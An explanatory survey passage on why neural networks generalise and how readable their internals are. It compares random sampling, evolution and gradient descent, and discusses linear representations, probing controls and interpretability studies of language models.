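Suppose the training data contain three of the four possible input combinations, with output 0 when both inputs are off and 1 when only one is on. Only OR and XOR fit these data. Of the 291 settings that produce one of them, 281 produce OR. Someone who draws settings at random until one fits will get OR 97% of the time, without using a gradient or any stated preference for simplicity. The result looks like skilful generalisation to the fourth combination if the true rule is OR, but it is wrong 97% of the time if the true rule is XOR.

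### Whether SGD finds the functions that random sampling favours

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, asked whether this bias explains the success of real networks. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and learned to separate even from odd handwritten digits using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection. They identified each function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, which leaves 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions that fit the training images perfectly. They trained the network a million times from different random starts, stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, and counted how often each function came up.

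For the other half of the comparison, Mingard and colleagues needed the probability of each function among random networks that fit the training data. Drawing random weights until a network happened to fit 10,000 images was infeasible, so they sampled a million functions from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches random networks with infinitely wide layers.

The two methods agreed closely. SGD made errors on 1.88% of test images on average and the Gaussian process on 1.61%. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under each method. Each function's two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, while the average function that fits the training data has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The favoured functions were also simple, as measured by how many images lie close to the boundary between the two labels.

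Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with Adam and other variants of SGD, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and with a recurrent network on film reviews. They conclude that, to a first approximation, SGD behaves like random sampling from the networks that fit the training data, and that the choice of optimiser has a smaller effect.

This is strong evidence about functions, but the agreement cannot extend to internals, because a Gaussian process has no weights or hidden units to read.

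### Guess-and-check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) sampled actual networks in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. Their "guess-and-check" procedure fills a network with random weights and keeps it only if it classifies every training image correctly. This amounts to evolutionary search without inheritance, since no guess builds on an earlier one. The number of guesses needed limits the procedure to tiny problems. A network that labelled images by coin toss would fit 16 of them once in 65,536 attempts on average, and each further image would double that number.

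Chiang and colleagues drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 in LeNet, a small image network from the 1990s, which had to separate two classes of images. Among networks with a similar loss, corrected for the size of the weights, those found by guess-and-check and by SGD had similar test accuracy. They also ran larger tests, with ten classes and 100 to 1,000 training images, using pattern search and a random greedy search, which use the loss but not its derivative. They argued from these results for the *volume hypothesis*, that solutions that generalise well fill far more of weight space than solutions that do not, so any method that finds a fit will probably find one that generalises well.

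Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced much of the match to the starting weights. Weights as large as those Chiang and colleagues used give very large outputs. As soon as such a network classifies all the training images correctly, its loss is almost zero and its gradient is tiny, so SGD practically stops while the images are still close to the boundary between the classes.

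With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, and 2,000 networks per method, SGD from those starting weights averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With standard initialisations, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check's accuracy did not change, because multiplying all the weights of a ReLU layer by the same positive number scales the outputs without changing the predicted class.

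Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check, which already fitted every training image, and SGD improved almost all of them. The best solutions must therefore fill only a small part of the fitting region, and SGD moves towards that part. Chance accuracy on this task is about 50%, so the architecture accounts for the larger gain, from 50% to about 83%. SGD then removes more than three quarters of the remaining errors.

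To separate the two influences further, they varied the network's width and depth. In wider networks, SGD's accuracy improved, while guess-and-check's accuracy and the chance that a random network fits the data stayed roughly level. The benefit of width therefore comes from SGD, which leaves more distance between the images and the decision boundary in wider networks. In deeper networks, guess-and-check did worse and SGD did worse or no better, so they attribute the harm from depth to the architecture. Their training sets were very small, and they do not claim that depth hurts in general.

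Chiang and colleagues had instead concluded that greater width enlarges the region of good solutions. They compared networks at the same corrected loss, but their correction divides by the size of the weight matrices, which is not comparable across widths. When Peleg and Hein corrected for how sharply the output responds to changes in the input, the trend reversed. They therefore base their main claims on plain test accuracy, which needs no correction.

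Peleg and Hein's results are harder to reconcile with those of Mingard and colleagues, who found that random sampling did slightly better than SGD. The amount of data probably explains part of the difference. With Mingard and colleagues' 10,000 training images, both methods get over 98% right, which leaves little room for a gap, whereas Peleg and Hein's 16 images leave much of the function undetermined. The two studies also set different standards for a fit. In Mingard and colleagues' main comparison, the Gaussian process had to match target values of −1 and +1, while guess-and-check accepts any network that gets the signs right, however narrowly. The stricter standard may account for some of the advantage that Peleg and Hein credit to SGD. Peleg and Hein also object that the infinite-width approximation does not apply to practical networks.

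### What theory adds about random fits

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied the dispute in matrix factorisation, the product-of-matrices setting in which Singh compared optimisers. They proved that guess-and-check generalises worse as the matrices get wider and better as the number of matrices (the depth) increases. Peleg and Hein measured the opposite effect of depth in image networks, so this effect probably depends on the problem.

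In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved a more general result for ReLU networks. Suppose that a small network of width w and depth d computes the true function closely enough. If a network of width W and depth D is drawn uniformly at random from those that fit n training examples, then with high probability its chance of being wrong on a new input is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. For w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the bound becomes useful at several times 200,000 examples, although the large network has about ten million weights.

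The proof counts the ways to embed a small network in a large one. Suppose the small network is 10 units wide and the large one 100. Ten units in each layer carry out the small network's computation. The other 90 have very negative biases and receive only tiny weights from the working ten, so their ReLUs output zero. The weights leaving those 90 units only multiply zeros, so 9,000 of the 10,000 weights between two hidden layers can take any value. The working weights can also shift a little without changing the output much, so the set of large networks that behave like the small one has nonzero volume. Given enough data, this volume is much larger than that of the networks that fit the data but generalise badly.

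In a network built like this, nine weights in ten would be random and varying them would have no effect, but recording the activations would quickly reveal the ten units that matter. The proof requires only that a great many such networks exist. A typical random fit may not have such a distinct core of units, and its structure remains an open question.

### Simplicity bias in evolved structures

The same counting argument applies to biology, with genomes in place of weights. A genotype-phenotype map assigns each genome the structure it builds, and many genomes build the same structure. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) used this argument in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* to explain why symmetry is so common. Specifying the bonds in a symmetric protein complex takes less information than in an irregular one, so random mutations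 produce symmetric complexes more often.

The effect grows quickly with the amount of information saved. Suppose a genome has ten binary sites. If a symmetric structure needs particular values at three sites, 128 of the 1,024 possible genomes build it. If an irregular structure needs particular values at eight sites, only 4 do. Mutation will produce the symmetric structure 32 times as often, even if the two are equally useful. In a reply to critics, Johnston and colleagues describe this as a strong bias in the *arrival* of variation, which acts before selection does. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) reports the same tendency in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, computer-drawn figures that grow from a few numerical genes.

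Ard Louis is an author of both this work and the study by Mingard and colleagues, so the two are more like parts of one research programme than independent discoveries. Together they make it hard to argue that finding simple solutions requires a gradient. Random mutation already favours simple solutions, and an ES with a wide search distribution also favours solutions that hold up under noise.

The parallel is weaker for readability, however. The symmetry of a protein complex is in the physical structure that a biologist examines. In a neural network, the counterpart to that structure is the function, which the hidden units help produce. A bias towards simple functions does not automatically make the hidden units simple.

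### How far the choice of optimiser matters

The volume hypothesis suggests that the choice of optimiser mainly affects speed. But Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the optimiser also changes what kind of solution a network reaches, and that researchers should design optimisers to produce the properties they want, as they already do with architectures. This is a position paper, but Singh's matrix experiments, where Adam missed a low-rank solution that gradient descent came close to, are a concrete example.

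Their position conflicts less with that of Mingard and colleagues than it seems to, since Mingard and colleagues compared functions only by their labels on a small test set (100 images in the main experiment). Two networks that label all of these images the same way may still differ on unusual inputs, in their robustness to noise, or in what their hidden units represent. "Second-order" differences in test labels could accompany large differences inside the networks.

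### A simple function and a readable mechanism

A simple function can have an unreadable mechanism, because simplicity depends on how a function's outputs vary with its inputs, while readability depends on how a particular network computes those outputs. For example, a network can compute a trivial function through many weights that largely cancel out. A very complicated function can also have a readable mechanism, such as a lookup table with one labelled entry per case.

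The three-unit network shows the difference for XOR. Its ten settings use four different mechanisms:

| What the two hidden units detect | When the output is 1 | Settings | Can a probe recover "both inputs are on"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only x₁ is on"; "only x₂ is on" | Either unit fires | 2 | No |
| "Both are on"; "neither is on" | Neither unit fires | 2 | Yes |
| "At least one is on"; "both are on" | The "at least one" unit fires alone | 2 | Yes |
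| "Only one particular input is on"; "anything except only the other input" | The "only" unit fires or the "anything except" unit is silent | 4 | No |

All ten settings compute the same function, so a study that compares only functions would count them as one. But four of them have a hidden unit dedicated to the concept "both inputs are on". In the other six, the hidden units have the same values for "both on" and "both off", so no probe of the hidden layer, linear or otherwise, could recover the concept. The two Picbreeder-derived networks that draw the same skull are a larger example of one function with two mechanisms.

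Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, deliberately produced the difference in trained networks. A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself at each step, so it can remember. In one of their tasks, the network receives two noisy streams of numbers and a cue that indicates which stream to add up. They trained 40 networks by ordinary gradient descent, using ten random seeds at each of four sizes of initial weights, and all 40 reached essentially the same solution. The activity moves to a different region for each cue, then along a line of resting states, where its position records the running total. A linear probe recovers the cue from this activity with high accuracy.

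They then trained new networks with a penalty for having activations whose weighted sums can reproduce those of an ordinary network, apart from the part that any network needs to give the right output. The penalised networks still learned the task, but their activity oscillated and did not settle on a line. In the first of these networks, recovering the cue as accurately required a nonlinear decoder. On a memory task with three on-off switches, the ordinary networks held each of the eight combinations in its own stable resting state, while the penalised networks had no such states for them.

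The ordinary and penalised networks computed similar but not identical functions. Ordinary networks usually did better under the conditions they had trained on, and some penalised networks did better when the input was very noisy. The penalty itself partly explains the loss of linear readability, because it directly discourages linear resemblance to networks in which the cue was linearly readable. So the experiment shows that less readable mechanisms exist for these tasks and that gradient descent can reach them when something pushes it towards them, but it doesn't show how common they are.

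The 40 ordinary networks are the more interesting half of the study for the comparison with evolution. Gradient descent reached the readable mechanism every time without any reward for readability. Gradient descent may be biased toward this mechanism, or the mechanism may make up most of the weight space that solves the task, in which case mutation would tend to find it too. Qian and Pehlevan trained all their networks with gradients, so their results fit either explanation.

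## Linear features in gradient-trained networks, why they are expected and where they fail

Researchers have often found that much larger networks are linearly readable too, like Qian and Pehlevan's ordinary networks. They named this pattern the *linear representation hypothesis*, which is the claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

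Some explanations of linear features depend on how gradient descent moves through weight space, which would give it an advantage over evolutionary search, while others depend only on the training data, which every search method has to fit.

### Strong patterns come first

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another, y = W₂W₁x, with no ReLU in between. It can compute only what a single matrix can, but it learns differently. Any target matrix splits into independent patterns, called modes, each with a strength s (its singular value). If the inputs describe animals and objects, for example, the strongest mode might separate living things from objects, a weaker one birds from fish, and a faint one robins from canaries.

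If the starting weights line up with the modes, each mode has its own weight a in the first layer and b in the second, and the network has learned the strength u = ab so far. With the loss ½(s − ab)², gradient descent changes a at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). When a = b, this gives

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The growth of u is proportional to u itself, so a mode that starts near zero grows exponentially, at a rate of 2s, until it levels off at s. In a one-layer network the equation is du/dt = s − u, and every mode closes the gap at the same rate. The table gives the time each mode takes to reach half its strength, starting from u = 0.001 with two layers and from zero with one:

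| Mode | Strength s | Two layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living thing or object | 4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Bird or fish | 1 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Robin or canary | 0.1 | 23.0 | 0.7 |

If training stops at time 8, the two-layer network has learned the first two modes almost completely and only 5% of the third. Its hidden activations vary along two directions, each encoding one of the main distinctions in the data. A linear probe would easily decode "living thing" from these activations.

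*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) worked out these dynamics and simulated a network with a nonlinearity between its layers to measure how much more slowly it learned than the formula predicts. In a simulation with five modes, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) found that SGD learns the modes in the same order as plain gradient descent but takes longer.

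The ordering comes from multiplying two layers and starting from small values, since the one-layer network also uses gradient descent and has no ordering. A search by tiny mutations would follow the same equation on average. But a and b start at about 0.03 here, so mutations of that size or larger would overwhelm the small starting values that the ordering depends on.

### Small norm or low rank

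We can expect few directions even without early stopping, because gradient descent on a product of weights favours particular solutions among those that fit. Take two unknowns with x₁ + 2x₂ = 2. Gradient descent on x₁ and x₂ themselves, starting from zero, ends at (0.4, 0.8), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. If we instead write x₁ = u₁² and x₂ = u₂² and run gradient descent on u₁ and u₂, starting both at 0.001, it ends very close to (x₁, x₂) = (0.001, 0.9995). Almost all of the sum comes from x₂, because u₂ grows exponentially at twice the rate of u₁.

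Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, studied the same effect in whole matrices. They generated a symmetric 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 and gave gradient descent 300 measurements of it, far fewer than its 1,275 free entries. They factorised the solution as X = UUᵀ, with U large enough to represent any rank. From small starting weights, gradient descent reconstructed the matrix well. They conjectured that this procedure converges to the solution with the smallest *nuclear norm*, the sum of the singular values, and proved it for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that their order of multiplication does not matter.

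Later work agreed that gradient descent is biased towards low rank but rejected the conjecture that it minimises the nuclear norm. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) found that factorisations lean towards low rank more strongly than a small nuclear norm would explain. Li, Luo and Lyu's *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) showed that, with two factors and a vanishingly small start, gradient descent is equivalent to a procedure that adds rank only as needed. It also gave counterexamples to the conjecture. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) proved that in some natural problems every norm grows towards infinity while the rank essentially falls to its minimum.

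A 2 × 2 matrix shows how a small nuclear norm can conflict with being close to low rank. Suppose both off-diagonal entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry is free. Setting the free entry to 0 gives singular values of 1 and 1, and the smallest possible nuclear norm, 2. Setting it to 100 gives singular values of about 100.01 and 0.01, so the norm is about 50 times larger, but the matrix is almost rank 1.

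For readability, low rank is the more useful property. When a network uses few directions, there are fewer to search for a concept, and a probe needs fewer examples to find it. But these results don't guarantee that the directions match human concepts. They did in the animal example because the strongest patterns in the data happened to be ones we have words for.

Low-rank solutions can also arise without gradients. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, drew 4,096 random settings for networks of one to 16 layers, fed them 256 random inputs, and measured the *effective rank* of the last layer's activations, which is low when a few directions carry most of the variation. Deeper networks had lower effective rank before training, and still did after gradient descent had brought the training error to zero. On a regression task with linear networks,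 they found the same bias with Adam, random search and CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also adapts the shape of its mutation distribution. They conjecture that low-rank solutions take up more of weight space in deeper networks, which is the volume hypothesis again.

Huh and colleagues' result with Adam comes from comparing shallow with deep networks. Singh compared optimisers on the same two-factor problem and found that Adam missed a low-rank matrix that gradient descent nearly recovered. The results seem to conflict, but both can hold, because depth can lower the rank under every optimiser while some optimisers still reach lower ranks than others.

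### What predicting the next word adds

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer an argument for why particular concepts should lie along straight lines in language models, which low rank doesn't explain. A language model turns the text so far into a vector f, holds a vector g for each word that might come next, and gives each word a probability proportional to exp(f·g). Jiang and colleagues assume that the text and the next word both reflect a set of yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" or "female". They ask why g(queen) − g(king) should point the same way as g(woman) − g(man).

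Their first argument uses only probabilities. In any text, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" equal f·(g(queen) − g(king)). Suppose that, for two such word pairs, the odds of the female word against the male one are 1 to 3 whenever the text leaves a person's sex open, whatever else the text is about. Then both word differences have the same dot product with every such f, namely ln(1/3) ≈ −1.1, so they are identical within the space those texts span. The argument does not depend on gradient descent, so a model that learned the same odds through evolution would have the same parallel differences.

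Real text rarely keeps the odds so constant. In their simulations, Jiang and colleagues nevertheless saw linear structure when they set the probabilities at random, so they looked for a second cause. Some texts settle the concept. After "Her Majesty the", the probability of "king" should be close to zero, and the formula gives that only if f·(g(queen) − g(king)) becomes very large. Let w₁ be the vector for texts that imply "female", w₀ the vector for texts that imply "male", and Δ the difference for one pair of words. The loss is

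exp(−Δ·w₁) + exp(Δ·w₀)

and every gradient step adds some of w₁ to Δ and takes away some of w₀. Because this happens to every pair of words, all the differences grow in the same direction.

Suppose w₁ = (1, 0, 0) and w₀ = (0, −1, 0), and two pairs of words start with the differences (0.3, −0.2, 0.5) and (−0.1, 0.4, −0.6). These differences point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.91. After gradient descent has raised the first two coordinates of each to 5, the differences are (5, 5, 0.5) and (5, 5, −0.6), with a cosine of 0.99.

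The third coordinate has no effect on the loss, so gradient descent doesn't change it, while mutation makes it drift at random. With 1,000 such idle coordinates, mutations of size 0.002 and 10,000 accepted steps, each idle coordinate drifts by about 0.2. Together they add a random component of length 6.3 to each difference, next to a useful component of length 7.1, and the cosine between two pairs of words falls to about 0.56. An ES would drift too, because its estimated direction contains noise in every coordinate. This toy case is a reason to expect tidier linear structure from gradient descent, though that is only a prediction. Despite the drift, a probe fitted to the text vectors f would still separate w₁ from w₀ perfectly.

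Jiang and colleagues proved the alignment only for part of the training problem, with text vectors held fixed or all vectors starting perpendicular and equally long. When they trained models with SGD on simulated data with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was between 0.971 and 0.997, and Adam gave a similar pattern. In Meta's language model LLaMA-2, differences for the same concept also aligned better than differences for unrelated ones, but much less closely than in the simulations. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, analysed linear models with fixed text vectors and found that gradient descent reaches, among the many solutions that minimise the loss, one that matches the log-odds of the words each text allows.

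These proofs apply to the last layer of a language model, because that is the only layer where the model multiplies its activations directly by the word vectors. Lee and colleagues object to the common practice of citing the proofs to justify claims about intermediate layers.

### The same geometry from counting words

Long before large language models, researchers noticed that king − man + woman is close to queen in *word embeddings*, the lists of numbers that methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn from how often words appear near each other. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) derived this from these co-occurrence counts alone, assuming that each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes and that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently.

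For the words king, queen, man and woman, let r be +1 for royal and −1 for common, and let s be +1 for female and −1 for male. Suppose the log of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often chance predicts is r·r′ + 0.25·s·s′, where r′ and s′ are the second word's values. Giving each word the vector (r, 0.5s) makes the dot products equal these logs. King is then (1, −0.5), queen is (1, 0.5), man is (−1, −0.5) and woman is (−1, 0.5), so king − man + woman is (1, 0.5), which is the vector for queen.

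A table of dot products determines the vectors up to a rotation or reflection, so gradient descent, a GA and an ES would all arrive at this parallelogram if they fitted the table exactly. Rotation makes no difference to a linear probe. Korchinski and colleagues computed the vectors by standard matrix algebra, without training. With Wikipedia counts and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the log table gave more accurate analogies than the raw counts. In their model, the analogies also survived added noise and the removal of the word pairs that made up an analogy.

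Word analogies form parallelograms in embedding space more reliably on some tests than on others. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe embeddings scored 75% on one set of analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

Co-occurrence counts can also produce curved arrangements. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observe that how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Each month's row in the table of counts is then the previous row shifted by one place. The best vectors for such a table are sines and cosines, and the two largest components place the months on a circle. Years of history do not wrap around, so the same reasoning gives a rippled curve instead. A linear probe can recover the date from this curve, and more components make the estimate more precise.

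These predictions matched both word embeddings and the internals of large language models. The circle of months remained even when Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence in which two months appear together, because the use of many other words also depends on the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the mathematics to other symmetries, including the sphere on which language models arrange celestial objects.

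Evidence from trained language models also suggests that the training data affects whether features are linear. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined 25 factual relations, such as the one from a country to its capital. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the model's activations for the subject (France) to its activations for the answer (Paris). They then tested whether using the map to edit the subject's activations changed the answer as intended. The success rate correlated strongly with how often the subject and answer appeared together in the training text (r = 0.82), and less strongly with how often the subject appeared at all (r = 0.66).

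Nearly perfect linear maps appeared once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B, regardless of the stage of training. Since the same optimiser trained all the relations in each model, it cannot alone explain why some became linear and others did not. It may still contribute, because the two-layer equation also predicts that gradient descent learns frequent, and therefore strong, patterns first.

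The explanations of linear features based on data assume that the search fits the data's statistics closely and that the model works by dot products. Evolutionary search on a large network often doesn't fit the statistics closely, and a network that plays a video game may not work by dot products.

### A board read from a list of moves

Othello-GPT is a small language model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board. Researchers tested whether it keeps track of the board anyway. According to Lee and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were only 62–75% accurate. Probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% at a middle layer.

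A stone's colour depends on who owns it and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for a stone of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's stone, and let t be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. A stone is black when m × t = +1. If the network keeps m and t along separate directions, black stones occupy two opposite corners of a square and white stones the other two. No straight line separates them, so colour is the XOR problem again, whereas a line can separate stones by ownership, which is just m.

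The network is equally readable either way, so the low score reflected the researchers' choice of variable. A comparison between an evolved and a gradient-trained network could go wrong in the same way if the two networks tracked different but equivalent quantities. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and data.

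### Adding around a clock

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as when five months after November (11 + 5) comes out as April (4). A network can compute it with angles. It places each number n on a circle at 30° × n, so 11 sits at 330° and 5 at 150°. Two identities from school trigonometry add the angles without leaving the coordinates:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

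For 11 and 5, these give −0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of the point at 120°, which represents 4, or April. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. April scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87. A second circle, on which consecutive numbers are 150° apart, widens this narrow margin, bringing April's total to 2 and the best competitor's to 1.

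In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer that gradient descent had trained on addition modulo 113, and reported that it used a procedure of this kind, with a handful of such circles. This result meets the most demanding standard of readability, which is that the network's algorithm can be recovered. Karkada and colleagues cite related work suggesting that circular representations may help large language models do the same kind of sum.

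The circles may come from the symmetry of the task rather than from gradient descent. As with the calendar, the task has a shift symmetry, since moving one number up by one and the other down by one leaves the answer unchanged. Karkada, Storan and their colleagues show that this sort of symmetry produces sines and cosines in word embeddings. Their theorems do not prove that an evolved network would use circles, but they make it a reasonable guess, and the task is small enough to test it.

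### Reading a large language model

Experiments on commercial language models also use linear readouts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) mainly studies Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its method, called the Jacobian lens, uses one matrix per layer, which describes how a small change in that layer's activations would change the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by this matrix, and then by the model's own word vectors, gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say at some point.

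When the model copied an unrelated sentence after being told to work out 3² − 2 in its head, the list contained "nine" at middle layers and "seven" at later layers. Neither word appeared in the output. Gurnee and colleagues also asked the model to think of a sport, and it answered "Soccer". After they swapped the direction for soccer with the direction for rugby, it answered "Rugby".

They then split the model's full representation of a concept into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. Swapping pure lens directions did so in 88% of trials.

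This is good evidence that some linear directions in a large model matter causally, which a probe alone cannot establish. But in roughly the first third of the layers, the lens gave noisy lists that made little sense, and the lens part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The lens also finds only concepts that have a single vocabulary item as their name.

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The model produced one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the question asked for the part of speech. The model was using information that the lens did not show, though other linear methods might have found it.

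The lens needs the derivatives of a finished network but not its training history, so researchers could apply it unchanged to an evolved language model.

### Crowded and curved features

The linear picture fails in several ways even in networks trained by gradient descent. One is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose a network represents five features in two hidden units, as directions 72° apart. If only the first feature is on, projecting the activation onto its direction gives 1 and projecting onto any other gives at most 0.31, so a threshold recovers the feature. If the first and third are both on, projecting onto either of their directions gives 0.19, while projecting onto the second, which lies between them, gives 0.62 although the second feature is off. The activation is the same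 as if only the second feature were on, at a lower strength.

The scheme works as long as few features are on at once, and a network with many units can store far more features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can store for later layers to read linearly grows exponentially with the layer's width, and that nonlinear decoding can do quantitatively better. It also notes that the next layer has only as many linear readers as it has units. Each layer must therefore do more than pick out single features.

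A linear probe can find features that no single unit represents, but a probe that scores well on examples with few active features may fail when many are active.

Some features are not single directions. Lee and colleagues list days of the week and months, which lie on circles; numbers, which lie on a spiral in models doing two-digit addition; and "onion" representations in a type of recurrent network, where an item's position determines the size of an activation rather than its direction.

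Features arranged in a circle, such as months, are a mild failure of linearity. No single direction represents "month", but a linear probe can still separate summer from winter, or any one month from the rest, because a straight cut can isolate any point on a circle. It can't recover the month's number, which jumps from 12 back to 1. Onion features, which form rings inside rings, are a worse failure because no straight cut can separate an inner ring from the ring around it. A comparison that used only linear probes would make a network with onion features seem unreadable, even though a probe that measured magnitudes could decode them perfectly.

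*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. The counterexamples support that judgement, as does the variation Merullo and colleagues found between relations within one model.

### Many small rules in place of one

A computation can lack a compact description even when its inputs are linearly readable. In Othello, a move is legal if the square is empty and, in some direction, one or more opposing stones lie between it and one of the player's own. A programmer would write a loop that scans outward from the square. A network can instead give one unit to each pattern, such as "this square is empty, the next one along the row is theirs, the one after that is mine". Each unit would be simple to interpret, but the network would need 960 of them to cover every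 length of run in every direction from every square where a move can be played.

Researchers who examined Othello-GPT in 2024 reported units that behave much like this. The same year, Yaniv Nikankin's group reported something similar for arithmetic in large language models. Many units each respond to a simple condition, such as the answer falling within a certain range, and their combined effect determines the result. Such networks have readable parts, but copying them out would not produce a short statement of the rules of Othello or the method of long addition. Kumar and colleagues regard collections of local rules as a sign of fracture.

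The search method may matter little in the Othello case. An ordinary layer has separate weights for each unit, so it can't reuse a rule from one part of the board in another. Unless the architecture shares weights between squares, any search method has to find the 960 patterns separately or find only some of them.

### What a probe finds in a network that has learned nothing

A probe can reach high accuracy for two reasons unrelated to what the network learned. The first is that the probe itself is flexible. On a layer of 512 units, a linear probe can fit any labels for up to 513 inputs in general position, and it has an even chance of perfectly separating 1,026 inputs with random coin-toss labels. Karkada and colleagues saw this effect when decoding years from word embeddings. When the probe had as many dimensions as training examples, its training error fell to zero and its error on new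 examples peaked.

Testing a probe on new inputs catches only some memorisation. If the same words recur in the test set, the probe can memorise a label for each word and apply it correctly to new sentences. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a control that gives each word a random label, fits the same kind of probe to those labels, and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real concept. If a probe reaches 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, only the five-point difference counts as evidence about the network.

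A second explanation is that the information was easy to read before training. For example, we can add one unit with arbitrary weights, h = ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.9x₂ − 0.5), to the two inputs of the XOR problem. The unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.1 when only x₁ is on, 0.4 when only x₂ is on, and 1 when both are on. The weighted sum 1.4x₁ + 2.6x₂ − 4h is then 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is XOR. A probe can read the answer perfectly from this untrained layer because a random nonlinear layer maps the inputs into more dimensions, which makes more functions of them linearly separable.

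To measure what the search added, researchers can run the same probe on the network at its random starting weights and count only the improvement. This control matters particularly when comparing search methods, because an evolved network that had barely changed from its starting weights could still score well.

Neither control shows that the network uses the information the probe decodes. To test this, researchers have to change the activations along the probe's direction and see how the output changes, as Gurnee and colleagues did with their swaps and Merullo and colleagues did with their edited facts.

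### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have fitted the same linear probes to an evolved network and a gradient-trained one that perform equally well. The closest is *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, which uses evolutionary search to find target activations for each layer and then fits the layer to them by regression, so evolution never acts on the weights. It compares the resulting networks with SGD-trained ones using collision entropy, which measures how spread out the activations are within each class of images and between classes. This gives some information about how tightly a network groups its inputs, but very little about which concepts a linear probe could recover.

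Since the fine-tuning experiments of Qiu and colleagues, network size is no longer a reason not to compare the two methods. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of one pretrained model to the same score, one with an ES and the other with reinforcement learning, and run the same probes and controls on both. But gradient descent did the pretraining, so both copies would begin with whatever linear features it had built. The experiment would show whether an ES preserves those features, but not whether evolution produces them. Testing that would require evolving a network from random weights on a task such as Othello or modular addition.

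## Experiments that train the same network by evolution and by gradient descent

Nobody seems to have run the probe comparison, but a few studies have trained the same network, or nearly the same one, by both methods and examined the results in other ways. Their findings seem to conflict. In networks that play video games, gradient descent produced tidier weights and more clearly specialised units. In small recurrent networks, evolution appeared to pack more information into each unit. Results also differ on which method's networks are more robust to noise in their weights.

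### Seven ways to train an Atari player

The Atari collection by Such and colleagues covers 55 games and seven training methods, with at least three runs of each from different random weights. Two methods are evolutionary, an evolution strategy (ES) and a genetic algorithm (GA). The ES tries 5,000 variants per update with noise of size 0.02. The GA creates 1,000 networks per generation by adding mutations of size 0.002 to copies of the best 20. The other five use gradients. A2C and IMPALA are policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely if it led to a good score. DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X are value-based methods, which learn to predict how many points each action will bring and choose the best.

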